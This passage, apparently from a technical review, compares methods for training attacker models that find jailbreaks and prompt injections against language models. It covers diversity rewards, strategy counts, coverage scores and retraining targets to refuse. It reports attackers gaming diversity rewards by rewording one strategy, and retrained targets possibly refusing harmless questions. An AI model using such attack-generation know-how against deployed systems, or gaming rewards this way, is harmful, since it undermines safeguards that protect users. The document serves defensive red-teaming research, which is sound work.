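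In tests by Zhao and colleagues, CRT's success rate depended heavily on its weights, so better weights might have closed much of the gap. Beutel and colleagues used the weights from the original paper, and the other two groups don't report theirs. None of the three groups tested DiveR-CT, which adjusts the weighting automatically. They did tune their own methods. Kwon and colleagues, for example, tried a range of values for each new setting.

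The CRT baseline that Kwon and colleagues built may also be flawed. They describe it as rewarding differences from prompts in a replay buffer, and the buffer for their own method admits only successful prompts that are unlike those already in it. If CRT shared this buffer, near-copies would never enter it, so repeating a prompt would not lower its bonus, which is the main purpose of keeping a history.

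All three groups also measured diversity in prompts from the finished attacker, whereas Hong and colleagues used prompts from all of training. This matters for CRT because it rewards the attacker for prompts that differ from its earlier ones. An attacker that spent each tenth of its training on a different trick would have found ten, but a sample taken at the end would contain only the last. A tester can save every prompt, so the whole run is arguably the fairer measure. Using the whole run wouldn't have helped CRT against Llama 2, where Lee and colleagues searched the training run and found nothing.

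Training settings can matter as much as the novelty bonus, so a baseline can fail for reasons that have little to do with novelty. When Zheng and colleagues ran several methods on shared code, batches of 256 prompts worked better than batches of 32 or 64 in most experiments. CRT did about as well without its KL penalty, but much worse when they also trained all of the attacker's weights instead of a small added set.

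Padmakumar and colleagues tried adding a diversity reward to their own method, so they had less reason to want it to fail. Their attacker gets its variety mainly from its instructions, which name a goal, a specific example of it and a way to disguise the request. After training without the diversity reward, its successful attacks were slightly less diverse than the untrained model's. Adding the reward made some attackers more varied and more successful on goals they had not trained on, but it also made training less stable, and other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. CRT's success rate varied just as unpredictably against GPT-4 Turbo, so a developer who uses such a reward should probably plan to train several attackers and discard some.

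## Tests that count distinct attack strategies

Kwon and colleagues grouped prompts by their embeddings, but counting strategies tests variety more directly. An attack's strategy is its approach, apart from its wording and intended harm.

Suppose a child wants a later bedtime and says, "Everyone in my class stays up until nine." The table compares three other sentences with this one. The embedding column shows what we would expect from a good model, not measured results.

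| Sentence | What is new | Word pairs shared | Embedding | Strategy label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "None of my friends go to bed this early" | wording | 0 of 8 | similar | same |
| "Everyone in my class has a phone" | goal | 3 of 6 | different | same |
| "I'll tidy my room if I can stay up until nine" | strategy | 2 of 10 | fairly similar | different |

A parent who has learned to ignore comparisons with other children can resist the first two sentences but might still accept the bargain. The first sentence looks newest when measured by word overlap, although it repeats both the goal and the strategy. With an embedding, the request for a phone would probably look newest. The bargain stands out as new only when the sentences are labeled by strategy.

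Word overlap was just as misleading when Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their attacker an entropy bonus. Self-BLEU, which measures that overlap, fell from 0.42 to 0.30. By that measure variety rose greatly, but the attacker had mainly reused the same approach in new settings.

### How much the goal affects an embedding

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, measured how far the goal of an attack affects its embedding. They had a language model write prompts that combined each of 50 harmful goals with each of several strategies, then compared the prompts in pairs. With one list of strategies and one embedding model, these were the average similarities:

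| What the two prompts share | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Goal and strategy | 0.72 |
| Goal only | 0.65 |
| Strategy only | 0.35 |

Changing the strategy lowered the similarity by 0.07, and changing the goal lowered it by 0.37. The gap was smaller with a second list and a second embedding model, but changing the goal always had at least twice the effect. An attacker rewarded for embedding distance would therefore usually gain more by reusing an old strategy on a new goal than by finding a new strategy.

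The effect can be large enough to hide near-total repetition. Song and colleagues scored ten attackers by average embedding distance, before and after removing the information about each prompt's goal. On one set of goals, the score of an earlier attacker, ADV-LLM, fell from 0.305 to 0.004, so nearly all its apparent variety came from the goals it had been given. The score of the team's own attacker barely changed, from 0.372 to 0.363.

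The goal may not always matter this much. In the second study by Tava, the untrained attacker's prompts for different requests were on average 0.232 apart, only 10 percent farther apart than its prompts for the same request. Tava used another embedding model and let the attacker choose its own strategies. Either difference could explain the weaker effect.

### A reward for strategy and a reward for content

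Song and colleagues trained their attacker with GRPO to write whole conversations of several messages. It wrote 28 conversations for each goal, and two kinds of diversity reward were based on comparisons between them.

The coarser reward favours strategies that are rare within the group. A language model reads each message and labels which of seven broad strategies it uses, if any. The model must support each label by quoting at least 15 characters from the message, and the software discards the label if the quotation does not appear there. This check removed about 1 percent of the labels.

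If $p_k$ is the share of a conversation's labels that belong to strategy $k$, and $\bar p_k$ is the average share across the successful conversations in the group, the reward is

$$-\sum_k p_k\log\bar p_k+0.3\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

Suppose strategy A has an average share of 0.8 and strategy B has 0.2. The reward is $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22, for a conversation that uses only A and $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61, for one that uses only B. The second sum is zero for both, but it slightly lowers the reward for conversations that mix strategies, so the reward for an even split between A and B is 0.71.

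This reward has no memory, so the attacker could earn it by using the same mix of strategies for every goal. It also can't favour a strategy outside the list of seven. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list cannot include new strategies as they emerge.

The finer reward is for new content, such as a different persona or output format. It compares embeddings after removing the goal, much as OpenAI's style-only similarity does. One part is the distance to the most similar conversation in the group, and the other is the average distance to the 16 nearest conversations in a store of recent ones. The store covers at most 15 training steps, and the software empties it every 20 steps, when it recalculates what to remove from the embeddings. The attacker can therefore earn the reward again for content it used earlier in training.

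Both rewards apply only to conversations that score above 0.45 for effectiveness. Without this condition, the attacker's diversity score rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but its success rate fell from 67 to 41 percent. CRT's added bonuses also allow diversity to rise while the success rate falls.

### Counting strategies at equal success

To evaluate the finished attacker, Song and colleagues used a separate dictionary of 397 more specific strategies. For each message, an embedding model retrieved the 20 nearest entries, and a language model identified which applied.

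An attacker with more successes will usually show more strategies simply because there are more attacks to count. To compare attackers at the same number of successes, the team borrowed a method from ecology, where longer surveys likewise find more species. They shuffled each attacker's successful conversations 80 times and calculated the average number of different strategies after one conversation, after two, and so on.

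The new attacker found 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6, and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro. SEMA, an earlier attacker trained without a diversity reward, was the strongest baseline in attack success but had one of the lowest diversity scores, so it was fairly easy to beat on variety. The new attacker also found more strategies than the four other baselines in the count, though the paper gives no ratios for them.

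CRT was not a baseline because it generates its own goals, whereas this test assigned them. The count therefore shows that an attacker can learn to use more strategies, but not how many an attacker trained with a novelty bonus like CRT's would find.

It is also unclear which reward produced the extra strategies, because Song and colleagues did not repeat the strategy count when they removed the rewards one at a time. They measured success and embedding distance instead. Removing the strategy reward lowered the diversity score from 0.26 to 0.24, and removing the content reward lowered it to 0.18. The larger drop is unsurprising, since the content reward is itself based on embedding distance.

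In another version, they based the content reward on n-gram overlap instead of embeddings. Diversity was unchanged at 0.26, while success fell from 67 to 61 percent. They take the lower success as support for using embeddings, but each figure comes from only 150 conversations, so the six-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### Coverage of unseen attacks

A count of strategies doesn't show whether they include the ones other attackers use. *PIPETTE* tests this for prompt injection, using two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. RL-Hammer's developers had tried rewarding low word overlap or high embedding distance, and PISmith has an entropy bonus that shrinks once the attacker succeeds often enough.

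The *PIPETTE* researchers estimated coverage in four steps:

1. A small language model reads each successful injection and explains, without task details such as names or account numbers, how it redirects the agent.
2. An algorithm looks for 32 components that can be combined, a few at a time, to approximate the embeddings of all these explanations. The components form the strategy dictionary.
3. For an injection from outside the training run, the algorithm finds the components that best approximate its explanation.
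4. A larger language model reads the descriptions of the top five components and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the injection. The researchers rescale the rating to run from 0 to 1.

Every 25 training steps, they rebuilt the dictionary from everything the attacker had found so far and tested the dictionary on a published family of injections that none of the attackers had trained on. If an attacker kept finding relevant strategies, its score should have kept rising.

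| Attacker | Score with Qwen3-4B as target | Score with Llama-3.1-8B as target |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | levelled off near 0.20 | levelled off near 0.35 |
| PISmith | flat or falling after the first 50 steps | flat or falling after the first 50 steps |
| PIPETTE's attacker | reached about 0.60 | reached about 0.77 |

PISmith's falling score reveals a weakness in the measure. Its dictionary drew on a collection that only grew, so true coverage could not have fallen. The researchers suggest that repeated strategies may have dominated the fitting of the dictionary, in which case a strategy the attacker had found only a few times could have disappeared from it. The score therefore depends on both how many strategies an attacker has found and how evenly it uses them.

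The scores are better for comparing attackers than for judging how much each one has missed. The grader's instructions assign a rating of 2 when the dictionary explains 30 to 75 percent of an injection, and that rating presumably becomes 0.25 after rescaling. A score of 0.20 therefore doesn't mean that the attacker found a fifth of the strategies.

The RL-Hammer paper also supports the claim that attackers can satisfy diversity terms by rewording a few strategies. It reports that its attacker earned diversity rewards by changing wording or letter case, or by adding irrelevant text, while reusing the same strategy. The *PIPETTE* paper doesn't make clear whether its RL-Hammer runs included those optional rewards, so the levelling-off may not be a test of them.

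### What the coverage reward changed

*PIPETTE* turns the score into a reward for its own attacker. A failed injection earns no coverage reward, and a successful one earns 1 minus its score against the current dictionary, so an injection that the dictionary fully explains earns 0. At each rebuild, the software keeps the old records and adds only new ones that score below 0.5, which stops repeated strategies from crowding out the rest.

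The attacker succeeded on more tasks than PISmith or RL-Hammer. Over its training run, it succeeded at least once on 71 percent of the tasks against Qwen3-4B, compared with 69 percent for PISmith and 33 percent for RL-Hammer. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 41, 27 and 25 percent, respectively.

PIPETTE's training schedule also differed from those of RL-Hammer and PISmith. On average, PIPETTE's attacker visited each task about five times during training and made six attempts per visit. The other two visited each task about twice, but RL-Hammer made 32 attempts per visit and PISmith made 16. The researchers did not report a run of PIPETTE's attacker without the coverage reward, so the reward's share of the improvement is unknown.

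### Moving the problem to the labeller

Strategy labels avoid some of the errors of text similarity, but their accuracy depends on the list of strategies and on the model that applies it. *PIPETTE* acknowledges that nobody has checked its grader against human labels. Song and colleagues check that quotations are genuine, but this check does not show that the labels are right.

A list of strategies can also include differences in goals and wording, which it was meant to ignore. Song and colleagues publish definitions of three of the 397 strategies. One covers requests for places to obtain illegal goods, which is partly a goal. The other two separate direct requests for guidance from indirect ones, which is partly a difference in wording. If many entries are like these, some of the 1.6- to 2.0-fold lead may come from differences in goals and wording.

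The length of the strategy list also affects the comparison. With all 397 entries, the new attacker used an average of 3.07 strategies per conversation and SEMA used 2.67. After Song and colleagues merged the entries into seven groups, the averages were 1.87 and 1.77. They did not repeat the main count with merged entries, so the new attacker's lead might shrink there too. But a short list can put very different attacks under one label.

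Training on labels also rewards the attacker for exploiting the labeller. The attacker could add a sentence that earns a rare label but doesn't help the attack succeed, and the quotation check would accept it. The main count would then include that strategy as long as the conversation succeeded. Using a different list and a different model for the final count reduces this risk somewhat, but the two models may make the same mistakes.

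Still, strategy labels seem a better measure than average embedding distance, provided that someone checks them. A person can read a sample of labelled attacks and decide whether the labels are right, but has no comparable way to check an average distance of 0.34. So far, neither team has reported doing such a check.

Trying the attacks on other models requires no labels. Song and colleagues trained their attacker only against Llama-3.1-8B, then sent the same conversations to newer models, with ten attempts at each of 520 goals. Against Claude Opus 4.6, their attacker succeeded at least once on 71 percent of the goals, compared with 24 percent for SEMA, whose attacks were less varied. But SEMA did better against GPT-5-mini, succeeding on 27 percent of the goals compared with 20 percent, and the two were almost level against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

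## Experiments that retrain the target on the prompts found

Developers look for attacks mainly to fix the target, so they can judge an attacker by how much its prompts help with that. They train the target to refuse one attacker's prompts, then test it with prompts from other attackers. If the first attacker covered more of the target's failures, the retrained target should resist more of the new attacks.

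Suppose a target has ten weaknesses. Attacker A finds two, and attacker B finds six, including both of A's. Training the target on A's prompts leaves four of B's six attacks working, while training it on B's prompts stops both of A's. Comparing the two results shows that B has better coverage, without requiring an embedding model or a list of strategies.

The inference fails if the target learns to refuse everything, because it would then resist every attacker but be useless. Training on varied prompts may make this more likely than training on one repeated question, because a target that learns to refuse questions on hundreds of subjects may start refusing harmless ones too. Testers can check for this with harmless questions that look like attacks, such as the 250 in *XSTest*.

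The results also depend on which attacks are used to test the retrained target. The target will resist the attacker whose prompts it trained on. It may also resist related attackers, such as those that started from the same collection of harmful prompts, but still be vulnerable to an unrelated one.

### One round of retraining

Zhao and colleagues took successful prompts from plain RL, CRT and DiveR-CT and paired each prompt with a refusal chosen at random from 50 that GPT-4 Turbo had written. They mixed these pairs with twice as many ordinary instructions and answers so that the target, GPT2-alpaca, would keep answering normal requests. They retrained the target on each method's mixture and tested it on three public sets of harmful prompts.

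The target resisted attacks best after training on DiveR-CT's prompts, followed by CRT's and then plain RL's. Plain RL had the highest attack success rate, but this gave it no advantage because the fixed mixture allowed each method the same number of prompts.

This comparison is the most direct evidence that a novelty bonus makes prompts more useful for retraining. CRT and plain RL used the same training algorithm, attacker and target, and neither method generated the test prompts. But plain RL was a weak baseline, because its printed examples all concern one anatomical word, and training a target to refuse that word is unlikely to make it refuse anything else.

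Zhao and colleagues also found that retraining generally did not lower the target's scores on four multiple-choice tests of general ability. Testers usually score such tests by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, so a model could do well on them and still refuse ordinary requests.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma-2b-it. They took 1,024 prompts from each attacker, had the target write refusals to them, and trained it on the results. The table gives the success rates of two GFlowNet attackers against each version of the target. Only one of them had the second stage of training on good prompts.

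| Prompts used for retraining | Success of one-stage GFlowNet attacks | Success of two-stage GFlowNet attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 85.2% |
| Plain RL | 11.1% | 81.1% |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 11.6% | 85.2% |
| One-stage GFlowNet | 11.1% | 88.1% |
| Two-stage GFlowNet | 0.7% | 3.8% |

Only retraining on the two-stage prompts helped much. The 3.8 percent figure favors that method, since the target had trained on prompts from the same attacker. A fairer comparison uses an untrained attacker that wrote prompts after seeing five known harmful ones. Its attacks succeeded 1.7 percent of the time after retraining on the two-stage prompts, and about 17 percent of the time after retraining on prompts from plain RL or the one-stage GFlowNet.

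Plain RL did slightly better than the novelty bonus here, the reverse of the DiveR-CT result. However, the novelty-bonus attacker had found no working prompts against this target, so the result is weak evidence about how a working bonus would compare. The novelty-bonus row also matches the untuned target's row exactly, including the spread between runs, so either the training had no effect on these attacks or someone copied the figures.

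### Retraining the target during the search

In both experiments, the attacker had finished its search before the target changed. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, retrain the target during the search, so that prompts the attacker has already exploited stop earning a reward:

1. The attacker trains for 1,000 steps against the current target, and the software saves the prompts that work.
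2. The target trains to refuse all the prompts saved so far.
3. The attacker goes back to its starting weights, and the software empties the store of old prompts it was learning from.

The full search lasts 5,000 steps and retrains the target four times. At the end, a fresh attacker learns to imitate all the saved prompts, as in the second stage of Lee and colleagues' method.

The reset is there because an attacker that has specialised in one kind of prompt may keep using it after it stops working. Yun and colleagues don't report a run without the reset, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the reset. The retraining adds only about 6 percent to the training time.

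They compared this method with earlier ones on four targets with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The attacker was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the judge was Llama Guard 2. For each method, they trained the target to refuse 1,024 prompts and then measured its defence rate, the share of attacks that did not produce a harmful response. These are the averages over the four targets, in percent, with standard deviations across three runs:

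| Prompts used for retraining | Defence against all six attackers | Defence against GFlowNet | Defence against Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 ± 2.8 | 3.5 ± 1.7 | 11.3 ± 4.8 |
| REINFORCE (plain RL) | 81.5 ± 3.1 | 62.9 ± 4.1 | 45.0 ± 8.3 |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 82.9 ± 2.9 | 60.8 ± 5.4 | 51.5 ± 7.7 |
| GFlowNet (two-stage) | 91.0 ± 2.8 | 97.9 ± 0.4 | 71.9 ± 4.1 |
| Active Attacks | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.0 | 99.6 ± 0.4 |

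The overall averages understate the differences between the methods, because two of the six attackers used no reinforcement learning and even the untuned targets resisted about 98 percent of their prompts. Without those two attackers, the untuned targets' average would be about 10 percent instead of 40. Each average also includes the attacker whose prompts the target was trained on.

The last column shows that after training on GFlowNet prompts, the targets still failed on 28 percent of the prompts from Active Attacks. This suggests that changing the target led the attacker to failures that the GFlowNet had missed. Of the same prompts, 89 percent also worked on the original targets, so the retraining did not create these failures.

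The printed examples show the same pattern. Against the smallest target, the six prompts from PPO with a novelty bonus are all about weaknesses in computer networks, and the six from the GFlowNet are all about how to find out where someone is or lives. The six from Active Attacks fall into six of the judge's eleven categories of harm.

Yun and colleagues therefore propose measuring diversity by category. Their score is the chance that two random prompts have different category labels. It is 0 if all the prompts are in one category and about 0.83 if they are spread evenly over six. PPO with a novelty bonus did fairly well on embedding distance but poorly on this measure. But the categories are broad, so an attacker that uses one trick in all of them can still score well.

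### How much did the novelty bonus add?

Training on prompts from PPO with a novelty bonus gave an average defence rate only 1.4 points higher than training on REINFORCE prompts. Each average varied by about 3 points between runs, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The defence rate was higher with the novelty-bonus prompts on three of the four targets, but nearly 5 points lower on the fourth, Llama-3.2-3B.

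Even a larger gap would not have isolated the effect of the bonus, because REINFORCE and PPO are different algorithms. REINFORCE is older and simpler, and it lacks PPO's limit on the size of each update. The bonus also included only part of CRT's bonus, rewarding low embedding similarity but not n-gram novelty.

Some of the novelty-bonus runs seem to have failed completely. The untuned Gemma target resisted 33.3 percent of the prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 47.1. Three runs would give almost exactly these figures if the target resisted every prompt in one run and none in the other two. The Qwen target shows nearly the same pattern. One of OpenAI's three CRT runs against GPT-4 Turbo may have failed in the same way.

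Yun and colleagues also used the prompts found against the smallest Qwen target to retrain nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters. The novelty bonus did better than REINFORCE on four models and worse on five. The differences were at most 2.3 points except on Llama-3.1-8B, where the bonus did better by 15 points. On six of the nine models, prompts from an untrained attacker shown five examples protected better than those found with the novelty bonus. Active Attacks gave defence rates above 97 percent on all nine.

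These results support the bonus much less than the DiveR-CT experiment does. Plain RL's prompts may have been unusually poor training material in the DiveR-CT experiment, or CRT's n-gram term, which is missing here, may help more than the embedding term. Nobody has yet compared full CRT with the same algorithm without its bonuses by retraining a modern target on each set of prompts.

### What 31.28 and 0.07 percent mean

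The abstract of *Active Attacks* describes an improvement in "cross-attack success rates" from 0.07 to 31.28 percent, a gain of more than 400 times. This sounds like one attacker before and after a change, but the figures come from attacks in opposite directions:

- Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28 percent of the time against a target retrained on GFlowNet prompts.
- GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07 percent of the time against a target retrained on prompts from Active Attacks.

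This is the same asymmetry as between attackers A and B, and it is good evidence that Active Attacks covers most of what the GFlowNet finds and more. The ratio of 400 is much less meaningful because it depends on very few successes. If each of the three runs used 1,024 test prompts, 0.07 percent is about two successes in total, and two more would have halved the ratio.

Both figures also come from one target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The 31.28 percent success rate has a standard deviation of 25.5 points, so the runs varied widely. Averaged over all four targets, the success rates are 28.1 and 0.24 percent, a ratio of about 117. The 28-point difference is more useful than the ratio, because a handful of prompts can't change the difference much.

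Some of the asymmetry also comes from the method's design. For its first 1,000 steps, Active Attacks is an ordinary GFlowNet attacking the original target, so its collection starts with the prompts that a GFlowNet finds most easily. But the ordinary GFlowNet had all 5,000 steps to search for other kinds of prompts, and it evidently missed many of them.

### Could the targets be refusing too much?

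After training on prompts from Active Attacks, Llama-3.2-3B resisted every prompt from all six attackers in all three runs, though a target that refused everything would get the same score.

The training may have encouraged this. At the settings that Yun and colleagues list, the target would train on each of the 1,024 prompts about 200 times. They don't mention mixing in ordinary instructions, which Zhao and colleagues did. Some prompts that the judge counted as successful attacks were harmless, including a question about how doctors treat tetanus and a request to research the laws against assault in Spain. Training on such prompts teaches the target to refuse questions it ought to answer.

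The retrained Qwen model did about as well as before on six general tests. One test uses school mathematics problems for which a model normally has to write out an answer. The model's score on it rose slightly, from 9.9 to 11.5 percent, so it can't have been refusing everything. But mathematics problems look nothing like attacks, and Yun and colleagues report no test with harmless questions that resemble them. It is therefore hard to know how much of the 99.7 percent comes from recognising harm and how much from excessive caution.

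### Training against several targets in GPT-Red

For *GPT-Red*, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker and a group of targets together. In each round, the attacker got a goal, such as extracting private data, and a place to put its attack, such as a search result that the target would read. It could try drafts on the target before submitting a final version. After software checked that the attack followed the rules, the target continued its task with the attack in place, and both models learned from the result.

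The reward has no novelty term. For prompt injection, the attacker gets a reward if its attack is valid and achieves the goal. For attempts to get forbidden content, a rubric measures how close the target's answer is to the most harmful possible answer, and filters reject implausible conversations and requests that already contain the forbidden material. Repeating an attack therefore doesn't lower the attacker's reward until the targets learn to resist it.

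The targets usually earn reward for both resisting the attack and completing the original task. This helps prevent excessive refusal, because a target that abandons every task in which it detects something suspicious would lose reward.

Wallace and colleagues plot the attacker's success against one target during training. Success falls when the target learns to resist a strategy and recovers when the attacker finds another. Later versions of the attacker were also generally better against all versions of the target, so the attacker was not just cycling through earlier strategies.

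Wallace and colleagues have weaker evidence that using several targets improves diversity. They trained an early attacker against nine frozen targets, then tried the attacks it had found for each target on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, so the attacker must have been adapting to individual targets. This rules out a single attack that works on every target, but an attacker that had learned only one narrow type of attack for each target would give the same result. They report no diversity score and no comparable figures for an attacker trained on one target, though they say they saw strong diversity when they read the attacks.

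In some of their other runs, the attacker did narrow to one style of attack, such as imitating the target's own reasoning. Three of their test sets come from attackers that had specialised in this way.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, holding out the strongest half of one attack set and some types of task for testing. On these unseen attacks and tasks, the model's defence rate rose above 50 percent, with a high of 89 percent. It also resisted all the human-written attacks from a 2025 competition; the one marked as a success was a grading error. The human attacks are the more independent test, but their writers had aimed them at older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

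In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained some targets against an attacker that was also learning and others against a frozen one. The targets facing the learning attacker became more robust, and did so faster. This supports training the attacker and target together, but the learning attacker may have been better because it was stronger, more varied, or both. Wallace and colleagues also describe testing GPT-5.6 for excessive refusal but don't publish the results.

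### Penalising repetition or making it fail

A novelty bonus lowers the reward for repeating an attack that still works, whereas retraining the target can stop the attack from working. Suppose one prompt scores 0.95 with the judge and an equally novel rival scores 0.60. If the bonus and the judge's score have equal weight, the attacker gains nothing by switching until the first prompt's novelty has fallen by 0.35. That might take a dozen repeats if novelty is measured against the nearest neighbours, as in DiveR-CT, and thousands if it is averaged over a long history. If the target learns to refuse the first prompt, that prompt's score drops to nearly zero and the attacker gains by switching immediately.

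Retraining the target also changes which prompts count as similar. If the target learns to resist the trick behind the football and wedding prompts on any subject, both prompts fail, however far apart their embeddings are. The attacker then has to find a new trick, and it gets no credit for novel prompts that fail.

Whether retraining the target makes the attacks more varied depends on how broadly the target learns. If it learns to refuse only the exact wording, the attacker can continue with a paraphrase. Tava's attackers and those in AdvGRPO came to produce less varied prompts even though their targets were also training, while in *Active Attacks* a single changing target was enough to increase variety. *Active Attacks* retrained its target much more heavily and reset its attacker, and either may explain the difference.

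A novelty bonus works from the first batch and doesn't require changing the target, so it also suits testers who can only query someone else's model. In *Active Attacks*, by contrast, the attacker can write tens of thousands of prompts between retrainings, with no penalty for repeating itself during that time.

Developers can combine a novelty bonus with a changing target. Yun and colleagues added the changing target to REINFORCE and to PPO with a novelty bonus, and both became stronger attackers. The PPO attacker already had the bonus, so the changing target must have added something the bonus did not.
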